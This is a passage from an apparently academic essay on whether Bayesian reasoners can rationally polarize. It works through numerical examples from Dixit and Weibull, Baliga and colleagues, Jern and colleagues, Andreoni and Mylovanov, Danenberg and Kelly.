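A trial of the large stimulus would restore it. That stimulus fails with probability 0.8 in states 1 and 2 and 0.2 in state 3, so its failure never favours a higher state over a lower one. If the government tried it next and it failed, Erin's average would fall from 1.52 to 1.32 and Felix's from 2.48 to 2.00. If it worked, hers would rise to 2.00 and his to 2.82. Both averages would move in the same direction either way, so Erin and Felix could learn something from a test at one end of the scale that they could not learn from repeated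 tests in the middle.

The linear-normal model is a standard case with the property. In it, people's priors are normal distributions and the signal is the true state plus normally distributed noise. After seeing the signal, each person's new mean lies between their prior mean and the signal. If Erin's prior mean is 1.7 and Felix's is 2.3, a signal of 3 moves both up and a signal of 1 moves both down. A signal of 2 moves them in opposite directions, but towards each other.

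With three or more possible signals, averages can move apart even when the property holds. Suppose a report can be low, middling or high. In state 1 it is equally likely to be low or middling, in state 3 it is equally likely to be middling or high, and in state 2 all three are equally likely. The property holds, but a middling report moves Erin's average from 1.70 to 1.64 and Felix's from 2.30 to 2.36. The property does always exclude polarization in the stricter sense that Dixit and Weibull adopted as their definition.

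### The objection from stochastic dominance

The stricter sense compares whole probability distributions instead of averages. One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every state, it puts at least as much probability above that state as the other does. Polarization then requires that one person's prior dominate the other's. After the signal, the higher person's posterior must dominate that person's prior, the lower person's prior must dominate that person's posterior, and at least one person's beliefs must change.

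Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) point out in *Polarization and Ambiguity* that Dixit and Weibull's examples do not meet this definition, because the averages or medians of two people's beliefs move apart but the distributions do not.

The stimulus example has the same defect. Erin's average fell, and her probability that the economy needs more than a small stimulus fell from 60% to 36%, but her probability that it needs a large one rose from 10% to 16%. Felix likewise now gives the small stimulus a higher probability than he did before. Each became more confident in the extreme they already leaned towards, and also slightly more confident in the other person's extreme.

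The direction in which an average moves can depend on how one measures the distance between states. Suppose the three sizes of stimulus are $100 billion, $200 billion and $300 billion. Then Erin's average goes down from $170 billion to $152 billion, and Felix's goes up from $230 billion to $248 billion. If the large stimulus is $1,000 billion instead, Erin's average goes up from $240 billion to $264 billion and Felix's from $510 billion to $696 billion. They now seem to have moved in the same direction, even though their probabilities before and after are the same as in the first case. Stochastic dominance avoids this problem, because a distribution that dominates another has an average at least as high on every scale that keeps the states in order.

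Medians are less vulnerable because they depend only on the order of the states. Both citizens begin with a median of 2. After the failure, Erin's median is 1 and Felix's is 3, whatever each stimulus costs.

### Why the strict form is impossible

Baliga and colleagues prove that no choice of numbers could fix the example. Their theorem covers two people who update by Bayes' rule, give positive probability to the same states and agree on the probability of each signal in each state. If there are finitely many states on one dimension, no signal can polarize them in the sense of stochastic dominance, whether or not the monotone likelihood ratio property holds.

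The proof, which Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011) gave in a working-paper version, compares the lowest state with the highest. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's probability for each state by

$$\frac{P(x\mid\theta)}{\text{the person's overall probability of }x}$$

so a state gains probability if it makes the signal more likely than the person expected, and loses probability if it makes the signal less likely.

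The lower person can move down only if, for that person, the lowest state does not become less probable and the highest does not become more probable. The signal must therefore be at least as probable in the lowest state as in the highest. By the same reasoning, the higher person can move up only if the signal is at least as probable in the highest state as in the lowest. Since the two people agree about these probabilities, both movements can happen only if the signal is equally probable in the two states, and that probability equals the overall probability each person gave the signal beforehand. Neither person then changes the probability of either extreme state.

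The same reasoning then applies to the next state up. Since the lowest state's probability is unchanged, this one must not lose probability for the lower person or gain any for the higher person. Both had given the signal the same probability, so both multiply the state's probability by the same number, which must be 1. Repeating the step for every state shows that neither person has changed any belief, so they cannot have polarized.

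In the stimulus example, failure has probability 0.8 in both extreme states, but each citizen expected it with probability 0.5. Both citizens must therefore multiply their probabilities for both extremes by 1.6. Failure is more likely in either extreme state than in the middle one, which moves the citizens' averages apart but also prevents their distributions from separating.

The argument requires a lowest and a highest state, and an unbounded range has neither. Dixit and Weibull also sketched examples in which the state can take any value in a continuum. Danenberg notes that the theorem does not cover these, so whether strict polarization can occur there remains open. Danenberg also shows that Bayesians can polarize on several dimensions at once, if one compares their beliefs on each dimension separately.

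### Polarization from ambiguity aversion

Baliga and colleagues offer their own explanation of polarization, in which people agree about the probability of every signal but do not follow Bayes' rule. It relies on ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix, and would also prefer the first urn when betting on black.

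In their model, a person has to predict something with two possible values, such as whether a child's reading ability is high (1) or low (0). She names a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth. If she predicts 1/2, she loses 1/4 whatever the child's ability. If she predicts 1, she loses nothing if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. The more she dislikes ambiguity, the more she adjusts her predictions so that she would lose about the same amount in both cases.

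She will see a test result before she answers, so she plans a prediction for each possible result, balancing her losses across all of them. Once one result arrives, the others no longer matter, and her reasons for hedging change. If she updated by Bayes' rule, she might now want to abandon the plan. Baliga and colleagues assume that she carries it out, which economists call dynamic consistency. They then work out what posterior would make the planned prediction the best one. This posterior must both reflect the evidence and offset the change in her reasons for hedging. Her hedging depends on her plan, which depends on her prior, so her prior can affect the direction in which she updates.

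Suppose the test has a high, a medium and a low result. A child with high ability gets these with probability 60%, 30% and 10%, and a child with low ability with probability 10%, 30% and 60%. A medium result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not change a Bayesian's belief. But in Baliga and colleagues' model, with their measure of ambiguity aversion set to 1, someone who starts 80% confident that the child has high ability moves to about 84%, and someone who starts at 20% moves to about 16%. With only two states, this does satisfy the strict definition of polarization.

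Dixit and Weibull prove that a neutral signal like this always polarizes two people whose priors are close enough to 0 and 1, as long as some other signal would have been informative. The most extreme signals never polarize people, because everyone updates in the direction those signals indicate.

Baliga and colleagues apply the model to an experiment that Darley and Gross published in 1983. The psychologists told some participants that a child came from a wealthy background and others that she came from a poor one, then showed everyone the same film of her answering some test questions correctly and others incorrectly. After the film, the first group raised its estimate of her ability and the second group lowered its estimate. In the model, two people with the same prior can diverge like this if their first pieces of information put their beliefs on opposite sides of a threshold, which is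 50% when the test is symmetrical. A medium result then pushes them further apart.

They defend this way of updating by arguing that any rule that breaks the plan does worse by the standards the person had when she made it. That is a reasonable defence of keeping to a plan, but it doesn't show that she was right to dislike ambiguity. Describing the change as learning is also odd, because she considers a medium result equally probable whatever the child's ability, yet her belief moves by 4 points. The model may describe how some people behave, but it doesn't show that Bayesian reasoning could have led them to behave that way.

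### What remains of the original claim

Dixit and Weibull set out to explain why the same failure leads some citizens to demand a reversal of the policy and others to demand more of it, and this part of their account still holds. Erin and Felix update without error and agree about how every stimulus would work in every state, yet they go from backing the same policy to backing opposite ones. The theorem rules out only the further claim that their beliefs diverge across the whole scale. None of this settles whether either of them had good reason for the initial leaning.

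A survey could also reveal the difference if it recorded how probable Erin and Felix thought each state. Their best estimates would move apart, but their probabilities would show that both had become less confident in the medium stimulus and more open to the other's extreme. The Stanford students in the death-penalty study marked a single scale, so their answers cannot be used to distinguish strict polarization from the weaker kind.

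The theorem also allows beliefs to diverge on a yes-or-no question that groups several states together. Suppose the medium stimulus fails with probability 0.5 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2 and 0.8 in state 3, and that Felix starts out surer of state 3, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three states. After a failure, Erin's probability that the economy needs only a small stimulus rises from 40% to 53%, while Felix's falls from 10% to 8%. They agree on how likely failure is in each state, but they disagree about what the economy probably needs if a small stimulus is wrong. Erin thinks it probably needs a medium one, which would have made the failure less likely. Felix thinks it probably needs a large one, which would have made the failure more likely.

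## How background theories can reverse what evidence means

Erin and Felix agreed about how likely each stimulus was to fail in each state of the economy. But in many disputes, how a finding bears on one question depends on the answer to another, about which people may already disagree. Jern and colleagues base their defence of polarization on such cases, starting with a game of chess.

Smith and Jones have left an unfinished game in the faculty lounge. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, glance at the board and agree that white has the stronger position. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player because she thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob concludes that Jones is better because he thinks Jones is playing white.

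Suppose that the better player is ahead in 70% of such positions, that Alice is 90% sure Smith has white, and that Bob is 90% sure Smith has black. Alice then assigns an advantage for white a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 if Smith is the better player, and 0.34 if Jones is. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.9 in favour of Smith, and Bob's is the same in favour of Jones. If Alice began at 60% for Smith and Bob at 40%, they move to 74% and 26% after learning that white is ahead.

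Alice and Bob see the same board and know the same amount about chess. They differ only about who has which colour, and either player could tell them. If they learned that Smith had white, Alice would put Smith's chance of winning at 78% and Bob would put it at 61%.

### Which networks allow contrary updating

Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks to say when this can happen. These are diagrams in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the probability of the second depends directly on the first. In the chess example, arrows run from "who is better" and "who has white" to "who is ahead". A variable with no arrow pointing to it is called a root and has a prior. Every other variable has a table of conditional probabilities, which give its probability for each combination of values of the variables that point to it.

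Jern and colleagues require both people to agree on the variables, the arrows between them and the conditional probabilities. The two may differ only in their priors for the root variables, as Alice and Bob do. Without this restriction, polarization would be easy to explain, because the two could disagree about everything.

Under this restriction, contrary updating is impossible in the simplest network, where a single arrow runs from the hypothesis to the data. The shared table fixes how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so everyone has the same likelihood ratio and updates in the same direction. Two people therefore cannot diverge, nor can they converge by moving in opposite directions. Any network that allows this kind of convergence also allows divergence, although psychologists had tended to regard convergence as sometimes reasonable and divergence as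 never reasonable.

Jern and colleagues then add a third variable, V, and consider seven ways of connecting it. In some of these networks, every path from a root to the data goes through the hypothesis. For example, a patient's age might affect the chance of a disease, and the disease might affect a test result. Two doctors who disagree about the patient's age will disagree about how likely the disease is. But if they both suppose the patient has it, they expect the same test result, so they still have the same likelihood ratio.

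In three of the networks, a path runs from a root to the data without passing through the hypothesis. V and the hypothesis may both affect the data, or V may affect both the hypothesis and the data, with or without an arrow from the hypothesis to the data. Person A's probability for the data D, if the hypothesis H is true, is then

$$P_A(D\mid H)=\sum_v P(D\mid H,v)\,P_A(v\mid H)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible values of V. Everyone agrees about the first factor, but the second is A's own background belief. Two people who weight the values of V differently can therefore end up with likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1. The proof that contrary updating is impossible without such a path covers networks of any size. Jern and colleagues only conjecture the converse, that every network the proof does not exclude can produce contrary updating for some choice of probabilities.

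### The death-penalty network

Their main application is the study by Lord and colleagues. H is now the claim that the death penalty deters murder, and V is the claim that most experts believe it does. Both are roots, and both affect what a study finds, because Jern and colleagues assume that researchers tend to find what they expect. If the experts are right, the facts and the experts' expectations favor the same result, and a study supports the truth 90% of the time. If the experts are wrong, the facts and their expectations favor opposite results, and Jern and colleagues assume for simplicity that either result is equally likely.

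Alice is 80% confident that the penalty deters but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. Bob is 20% confident that it deters but thinks there is an 80% chance that the experts believe it does. So both suspect that the experts disagree with them. Jern and colleagues compare this to the false uniqueness effect, in which people sometimes expect that other groups do not share their beliefs.

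Alice and Bob then read one study that finds a deterrent effect and one that does not. If the experts are right, this pair of findings has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Alice's calculation has four cases:

| Case | Alice's prior | Probability of the two findings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deters, and experts think so | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 |
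| It deters, but experts think not | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.1600 |
| It does not deter, but experts think it does | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.0100 |
| It does not deter, and experts think not | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 |

The products add up to 0.1988, and the two cases where the penalty deters make up 0.1744 of that. Alice therefore moves to 87.7%, and by the same arithmetic Bob moves to 12.3%.

Alice and Bob both raise their probability that the experts are wrong from 68% to 86%, because conflicting studies are more likely when the experts are wrong. But Alice thinks the experts probably deny that the penalty deters, so she takes their likely error as evidence that it does. Bob, who thinks the experts probably affirm deterrence, draws the opposite conclusion.

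A single pro-deterrence study would have moved Alice and Bob in the same direction. If experts believe in deterrence, such a study has a probability of 0.9 if the penalty deters and 0.5 if it does not. If experts deny deterrence, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The study favours deterrence in both cases, so it raises Alice's confidence in deterrence to 93% and Bob's to 33%. But the conflicting pair of studies favours deterrence if the experts deny it and counts against deterrence if they believe in it.

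The same condition holds for any V with two values that is independent of H. If a person gives V a probability of $v$, then

$$P(D\mid H)-P(D\mid\neg H)=v\,d_1+(1-v)\,d_0$$

where $d_1$ is the difference that H makes to the probability of the data when V is true, and $d_0$ is the difference it makes when V is false. If $d_1$ and $d_0$ have the same sign, everyone moves in the same direction. If they have opposite signs, the direction depends on $v$. Danenberg credits Benoît and Dubra, in a paper from 2019, with a general account of which public signals can polarize people on one question when there is one other thing they are unsure of. They used it as a step towards explaining polarization between groups.

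In this network, more studies will lead Alice and Bob to agree only if the experts are right. In that case, about 90% of studies will support the true answer, and both readers will learn it. If the experts are wrong, the studies will keep splitting evenly, and Alice will approach 94% and Bob 6%.

The result also depends on how strongly expectations influence research. If a mistaken consensus led 90% of studies to support it, the same share as for a correct consensus, the conflicting pair would have a probability of 0.09 in all four cases, and neither reader would change their beliefs.

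### How well the network fits the students

Jern and colleagues compare the network's predictions with the students' answers after each study. As they read the results, both groups moved towards the finding of the first study they read, and each moved further when the finding supported its view. The network predicts both patterns. The one misfit they find is that supporters became slightly more confident in deterrence when the study against it came second, whereas the network predicts that they would become less confident. Lord and colleagues did not report how much the answers varied, so it is hard to tell whether this misfit matters.

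The assumption about experts is more doubtful, because Lord and colleagues had selected students who thought the research supported their view. If Alice and Bob each think there is an 80% chance that the experts agree with them, the conflicting studies move Alice to 69% and Bob to 31%, which brings them closer together. A student could believe that the research supports her view but the experts don't, though that seems unusual.

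Jern and colleagues claim only that their network is a plausible explanation of the experiment, one that the published results do not rule out. They also offer a second network without experts. In this network, V is now the strength of the deterrent effect, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), and the penalty counts as a deterrent if V is 3 or 4. A study reports the true strength 70% of the time and each of the other three values 10% of the time. Alice gives strengths 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and Bob gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

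Suppose one study reports a very weak effect and the other a very strong one. The probability of this pair of results is 0.07 if the true strength is 1 or 4, and 0.01 if it is 2 or 3. Alice's confidence rises from 80% to 85%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 15%. As with the failed stimulus, the evidence favours both extremes over the middle, and each reader already thought one extreme much more likely than the other. This version seems more plausible for the students, although it assumes that they read one study as showing a very strong effect and the other a very weak one.

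### When a worldview is the background belief

The background belief can be much broader than an opinion about experts. In an experiment Batson published in 1975, participants read a story in which church leaders conspired to hide new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The more religious participants became more certain of their beliefs, and the less religious became less certain of theirs.

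Jern and colleagues explain this with a variable for worldview. On the Christian worldview, Jesus was probably the son of God, and if he was, the probability that people frequently challenge his followers' faith is 60%. On the secular worldview, he probably was not, and if he was, that probability is only 1%. If he was not the son of God, the probability is 40% on both worldviews. A reader who is 90% confident in the Christian worldview starts out 82% confident that Jesus was the son of God and rises to 87% after learning of such challenges. A reader who is only 10% confident in that worldview falls from 18% to 14%.

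The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on how it describes the evidence. The network represents the evidence only as a challenge to the faith, whereas the participants had read about a specific discovery whose content counted against their belief. A believer who accepted the story as true would need a reason to treat the discovery as just another challenge, and the network does not provide one.

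Jern and colleagues suggest a similar account of a 1991 study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable even in a safe plant, and that safety depends on whether the safeguards work. Opponents may have thought that a safe plant should not break down at all. The two groups would then disagree about whether the accident was more typical of a safe plant or an unsafe one.

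### What random networks can show

Jern and colleagues chose the numbers in these examples to produce divergence. To test whether divergence depends on carefully chosen numbers, they also generated numbers at random for the three networks that allow contrary updating. In each trial, two simulated people shared the same random conditional probabilities but had different random priors for the roots. In one version, all probabilities between 0 and 1 were equally likely, and in the other, most were close to 0 or 1. Jern and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each version of each network.

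The two people diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. The highest rates, 10.0% and 11.7%, came from the network with a four-valued background variable, such as the strength of deterrence. This network cannot produce contrary updating if that variable has only two values.

So divergence does not require finely tuned numbers. But the percentages do not estimate how often real disagreements take this form, because people do not acquire their beliefs at random. Jern and colleagues say one could instead collect networks that represent everyday problems and count how many lead to divergence.

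In the simulations, a trial qualified if both people's beliefs moved by more than a thousandth of a percentage point in the required directions, whether or not they started on opposite sides of the question.

The simulations with random priors also don't address what most needs explaining in the death-penalty study, which is why people's background beliefs would be correlated with their views on the question. When H and V are independent causes of the data, the direction in which a person moves depends only on her view of V. Believers and sceptics will therefore separate as groups only if their views of V are correlated with their views of H, as Alice's and Bob's are.

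### Whether the belief is used twice

Lord and colleagues criticized the students for using one belief twice, first to discount an unwelcome study and then to draw support from what remained. Jern and colleagues reply that correct inference can work this way. When two findings conflict, a Bayesian may conclude that the less likely one is probably spurious and become more confident in the other. In their account, the belief she strengthens is also her reason for discounting the less likely finding.

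The death-penalty network offers a way to test this reply. Alice's likelihood ratio for the two studies is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.09+0.8\times0.25}{0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.09}=\frac{0.218}{0.122}\approx1.8$$

The 0.2 and 0.8 are Alice's probabilities about the experts, and the ratio does not depend on her confidence in deterrence. Someone who shared her view of the experts but gave deterrence only a 20% chance would have the same ratio. That person's confidence in deterrence would rise to 31%, moving away from their initial view. Alice uses her belief in deterrence only once, as her prior, and interprets the evidence using a separate belief about the experts.

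The network about the strength of deterrence gives the same result. Alice's confidence in deterrence rose from 80% to 85% when the two studies reported a very weak and a very strong effect, but it would have fallen to 71% if they had reported a fairly weak and a fairly strong one. Her initial confidence was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from her more detailed beliefs. She thought a very strong effect was six times as likely as a very weak one, but a fairly strong effect was only twice as likely as a fairly weak one.

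This is true of Bayesian updating in general, because a likelihood ratio does not depend on how probable the claim is. Jern and colleagues are therefore right that a person can discount a study and benefit from doing so without making a mistake. But their description of the reasoning concedes too much to the critics, because confidence in the disputed claim is not enough to justify the benefit. Someone who has no other reason to doubt the unwelcome study should be as confident in the claim after reading one study on each side as she was before.

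Even with a good reason to discount the unwelcome study, Alice should not discount it too much. She ends at 88% because she still gives it some weight. If she had ignored it entirely, she would have ended at 93%. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have made this mistake. They also describe a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin lands on red, black or green, which no background belief could justify.

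### Trust in sources

People often trust different sources, and this can polarize them even if they start with the same view of the question. Suppose two laboratories test the water downstream of a factory. A campaign group's laboratory reports that the factory has poisoned the river, and the company's laboratory reports that it has not. Before seeing the reports, Hana and Ivo both think there is a 50% chance that the factory has poisoned the river. They agree that a competent laboratory gives the right answer and that an incompetent one is equally likely to give either answer. Hana thinks the campaign group's laboratory has an 80% chance of being competent and the company's has a 20% chance, while Ivo assigns the same probabilities the other way round.

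For Hana, the campaigners' report has a probability of 0.9 if the factory has poisoned the river and 0.1 if it has not, a ratio of 9. The company's report has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, a ratio of 2/3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6, which raises her probability that the factory has poisoned the river to 86%. Ivo's falls to 14%.

This requires much less distrust than the single doubtful source did, because Hana and Ivo do not think either laboratory tends to give the wrong answer. It is enough that the laboratories contradict each other and that Hana and Ivo trust them unequally.

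Different initial views of the river would not have been enough. Suppose Hana begins at 80% and Ivo at 20%, but both give each laboratory a 50% chance of being competent. The two reports then cancel out, and neither Hana nor Ivo changes their view of the river, but their trust in the laboratories does change. Hana now gives the campaigners' laboratory a 53% chance of being competent and the company's only 13%, because she thinks the company's answer was probably wrong. Ivo now trusts the company's laboratory more than the campaigners'.

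Now suppose the same laboratories disagree in the same way about a second factory, on another river, and Hana and Ivo both start at 50%. Hana moves to 70% and Ivo to 30%. Their disagreement about the first river led them to trust different laboratories, so they now disagree about the second river too, although they had agreed about it before. Neither has made an error in updating. As with the doubtful source, testing the laboratories on samples with known contents could help.

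### When the background belief comes from private evidence

People's background beliefs may also differ because they have seen different evidence. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) gives the example of a large country deciding whether to help rebels overthrow a dictator in a small one. Citizens have paid varying attention to the dictator over the years, so some think he is hostile and others think he is fairly moderate. As they learn more about the rebels, they may come to agree about what the rebels are like. But those who think the dictator is hostile may conclude that the rebels would be better, while the others conclude that they would be worse.

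In the formal model, people judge whether two unknown facts match, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Everyone starts with the same priors. Each person receives one private clue about the first fact, and everyone sees a series of public clues about the second. Before the public clues arrive, the private clue is useless, because knowing only one fact does not help anyone judge whether the two match.

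Suppose that private clues are right 80% of the time and public ones 70% of the time. If two people have received opposite private clues, their probabilities that the facts match are as follows:

| Public clues for 1 minus public clues for 0 | Private clue was 1 | Private clue was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 | 76% | 24% |
| Very many | 80% | 20% |

The two people agree about what every public clue means for the second fact. As they become more certain of it, their private clues about the first fact matter more, and the gap between their beliefs grows. Andreoni and Mylovanov prove that the expected size of the disagreement never falls as public clues about the second fact accumulate. If the public clues cover both facts, the disagreement eventually disappears.

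Polarization also disappears if the two people tell each other their private clues, which cancel out and return both people to 50%. So the model shows only that people can polarize while sharing all the recent, public evidence, not while sharing all their evidence. It also suggests discussing the older evidence behind people's background beliefs as a remedy. Seeing what others choose should have the same effect if everyone trusts the others to reason well, because their choices reveal their private clues. In Andreoni and Mylovanov's laboratory experiment, however, a sizeable minority of participants kept their opposing views even after seeing the others' choices.

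### Polarization on several issues at once

In the models so far, people polarize on a question because they are unsure about something else. Danenberg shows that they can polarize on every issue under discussion at once, with each issue serving as the background for the others. In his example, Lena and Hugo want to know whether the liberal or the conservative policy is best on each of two issues, the economy and immigration. Lena leans towards the liberal answers and Hugo towards the conservative ones. They then learn that either both liberal policies are best or both conservative policies are. This news is equally likely in either case.

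| Best policies | Lena before | Lena after | Hugo before | Hugo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal economic, conservative immigration | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative economic, liberal immigration | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Lena's probability that the liberal economic policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and Hugo's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens on immigration. The news moved them further apart on both issues, even though it contained no information about which side was right. More news of the same kind would not reduce their disagreement, because it could not distinguish between the two remaining combinations.

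The death-penalty network works in the same way. Alice's confidence rose from 80% to 88% both that the penalty deters and that the experts deny it, while Bob's fell from 20% to 12% on both claims. Both of them had taken the two studies as evidence that the experts were wrong, and therefore that the two claims are either both true or both false.

If Lena and Hugo had instead learned that exactly one of the liberal policies is best, both would have moved to a probability of 1/2 on each issue and agreed completely. Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two possible answers to each, only news that the issues go together can polarize people permanently on both.

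When each issue has more than two possible answers, other news can also polarize people if it meets three conditions. First, it must rule out some combinations of answers, and both extremes of each issue must appear among the combinations it rules out and among those it leaves possible. Second, it must not clearly favor high or low answers overall. Third, it must not always pair a high answer on one issue with a low answer on the other. For example, if each issue has a liberal, a moderate and a conservative answer, news that rules out only the all-liberal and all-conservative combinations can polarize people.

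But two Bayesians cannot be nearly certain that they will move far apart. In another of Danenberg's examples, both people give the polarizing news a probability of $1-\delta$, and the news widens the gap between them by $\delta/2$ on each issue. If they are 50% sure that the news will come, it widens the gap by 25 percentage points, but if they are 90% sure, it widens the gap by only 5.

Danenberg suggests that people may receive such news when they come to see certain combinations of political views as inconsistent. The suggestion works only if they learn something about which policies are best. If Lena learns only that commentators rarely combine a liberal view with a conservative one, she needs a further reason to think that a mixed set of policies would be a mistake.

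### What remains impossible

Although Lena and Hugo moved apart on each issue, they did not move apart on every combination of positions. Lena became more confident that the liberal policies are best on both issues, but her probability that the conservative policies are best on both also doubled, from 1/8 to 1/4. Danenberg considers stronger kinds of polarization that would rule this out.

One definition of polarization requires people to diverge on every claim that the right answers on several issues are all above certain levels, such as the claim that the conservative policy is best on both of two issues. This can happen after a single signal. Suppose Lena gives 80% to the all-liberal combination, 10% to the all-conservative one and 5% to each mixed one, while Hugo gives 5% to the all-liberal combination, 55% to the all-conservative one and 20% to each mixed one. They see a signal that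 is certain to appear if the all-liberal combination is right, has a probability of 1/2 if the all-conservative one is right, and cannot appear otherwise. Lena's probability for the all-conservative combination falls from 10% to 6%, and Hugo's rises from 55% to 85%.

Polarization of this kind cannot last if both people keep receiving signals of the same type indefinitely. In the long run, each combination of answers is either ruled out for both people or for neither. Lena's and Hugo's probabilities for the all-conservative combination must both fall to zero if it is ruled out, and both rise if it is not. In the example, the signal is twice as likely under one combination as under the other, so Lena and Hugo would eventually learn which is right.

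The strictest kind of polarization is stochastic dominance, extended to several issues. It also requires people to diverge on claims such as "the conservative policy is best on at least one issue". The example doesn't meet this requirement, because Hugo's probability for that claim falls from 95% to 85%. Danenberg proves that no signal can produce this kind of polarization. This result extends Baliga and colleagues' theorem from one dimension to any finite number.

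The proof adapts the one for a single dimension, replacing the lowest and highest states with the all-liberal and all-conservative combinations. Lena cannot become more confident in the all-liberal combination and less confident in the all-conservative one while Hugo does the reverse.

Surveys usually ask about one issue at a time, and people who follow Bayes' rule can move in opposite directions on every issue. A survey that asked about combinations of positions could be a stricter test. If liberals became more confident in the all-liberal combination and less confident in the all-conservative one, while conservatives did the reverse, they could not all be Bayesians who agreed about how likely the evidence was under each combination.

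## Kelly on dogmatism and selective scrutiny

Unlike the people in the models so far, real readers don't notice everything relevant in what they read. Someone who spends an hour on a study may find a fault she would have missed in five minutes, and people tend to spend more time on studies they disagree with. Examining evidence against one's view more closely than evidence for it is called selective scrutiny. Kelly argues that it can make two people's views diverge and still leave both with reasonable beliefs. He contrasts it with a cruder way of protecting a view, which he considers plainly unreasonable.

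### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Borges traces the argument for the cruder way, ignoring contrary evidence, to a lecture Saul Kripke gave in Cambridge in 1972. Suppose someone knows that the death penalty deters murder. Any evidence that it doesn't must then be misleading, because it supports a falsehood. It makes sense to ignore misleading evidence, so she may ignore all evidence against deterrence, whatever it turns out to be. Each step seems plausible, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore every objection to it.

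Kelly's version is about justified belief instead of knowledge. It relies on the principle that a person who justifiably believes one thing, and sees that another follows from it, justifiably believes the other too. Two people with opposing views who reasoned this way would polarize on any mixed body of evidence, because each would dismiss the evidence that favoured the other's view.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman published the standard solution in 1973. Before the contrary evidence arrives, the believer may well be justified in thinking that any such evidence would mislead her. But when it arrives, it may take away her justification for the original belief, and with it her justification for calling the evidence misleading. So she may never be entitled to dismiss evidence she actually has. Evidence against deterrence is misleading exactly when the penalty deters, so she should be as confident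 that the evidence is misleading as she is that the penalty deters. If she starts at 80% confidence in both and reads a study with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, both fall to 50%.

This does not help with a person who deliberately avoids the evidence. Kelly quotes an anecdote from Charles Sanders Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce could have kept whatever justification he had by not reading it. But the advice is good only if free trade is certainly right. If Peirce was only fairly sure of it, reading the newspaper might have corrected a mistake.

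### Two versions of Cebes

In the experiments on polarization, people usually pay more attention to unwelcome evidence, unlike Kripke's dogmatist, who pays less. Kelly explains why this difference matters with two stories about Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*. In both, Cebes is sure that humans do not have immortal souls, and Socrates gives him an argument that they do.

In one story, Cebes reasons that the conclusion of Socrates' argument is false and that no sound argument has a false conclusion, so he infers that the argument must contain a hidden flaw without looking for it. In the other, he also suspects a flaw, but he goes through the argument until he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would have missed this if he had read less carefully, and he read carefully only because he disliked the conclusion.

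In both stories, Cebes keeps his belief that souls are not immortal, and he might have accepted the argument if he had not already held that belief. If he looks no further, he can defend his rejection only by repeating that souls are not immortal. But if he finds the flaw, he can point to it, and it would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality had pointed it out. His belief explains how he came to find the flaw, but the flaw is his reason for rejecting the argument.

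Kelly allows that it is sometimes right to reject an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. Zeno's contemporaries were justified in rejecting his arguments that nothing moves, although they probably could not have said where the arguments failed. But few people have grounds for a view about deterrence as strong as the grounds Zeno's contemporaries had for believing that things move.

Kelly's defence of polarization applies the second story to ordinary evidence, in these steps:

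1. People examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and look harder for other ways to explain it.
2. The extra effort sometimes turns up real flaws and plausible explanations that a quicker reader would miss.
3. A real flaw or a plausible rival explanation is a good reason to give the evidence less weight, whatever led the person to look for it.
4. How confident a person should be depends on the reasons she is aware of, including the flaws and rival explanations she has found.
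5. Two people who read the same studies can therefore become aware of different reasons, and can reasonably move apart.

### Flaws and rival explanations

Kelly supports the claim about flaws by citing experiments by Jonathan Evans and others, in which people spotted a fallacy more easily when they disbelieved the conclusion. He thinks the same happens with faults in statistical studies. The death-penalty experiment is not an ideal test of this, because the cards both groups read already included critics' objections to each study. If the students merely gave those objections different weights, Kelly's defence does not apply to them.

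The search for rival explanations works less directly. Suppose Mara is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and Nils is 20% confident. They learn that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. At first, both think this result has a probability of 0.8 if the penalty deters and 0.5 if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Mara is satisfied with deterrence as the explanation, and her confidence rises to 86%. Nils looks for another explanation. Both know that many retired people live in the state, but only Nils realizes that this could account for the low murder rate. He now thinks the result had a probability of 0.9 if the penalty deters and 0.75 if it does not. The ratio is then only 1.2, so his confidence rises to 23% instead of 29%.

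They then read about another pair of states, where the one with the death penalty has more murders. At first sight, this counts against deterrence as strongly as the first comparison counted for it. Nils accepts it, but Mara thinks of another explanation, which weakens it as much as his explanation weakened the first comparison. Mara ends at 84% and Nils at 16%, so the two comparisons together moved them apart, even though each one moved both of them in the same direction.

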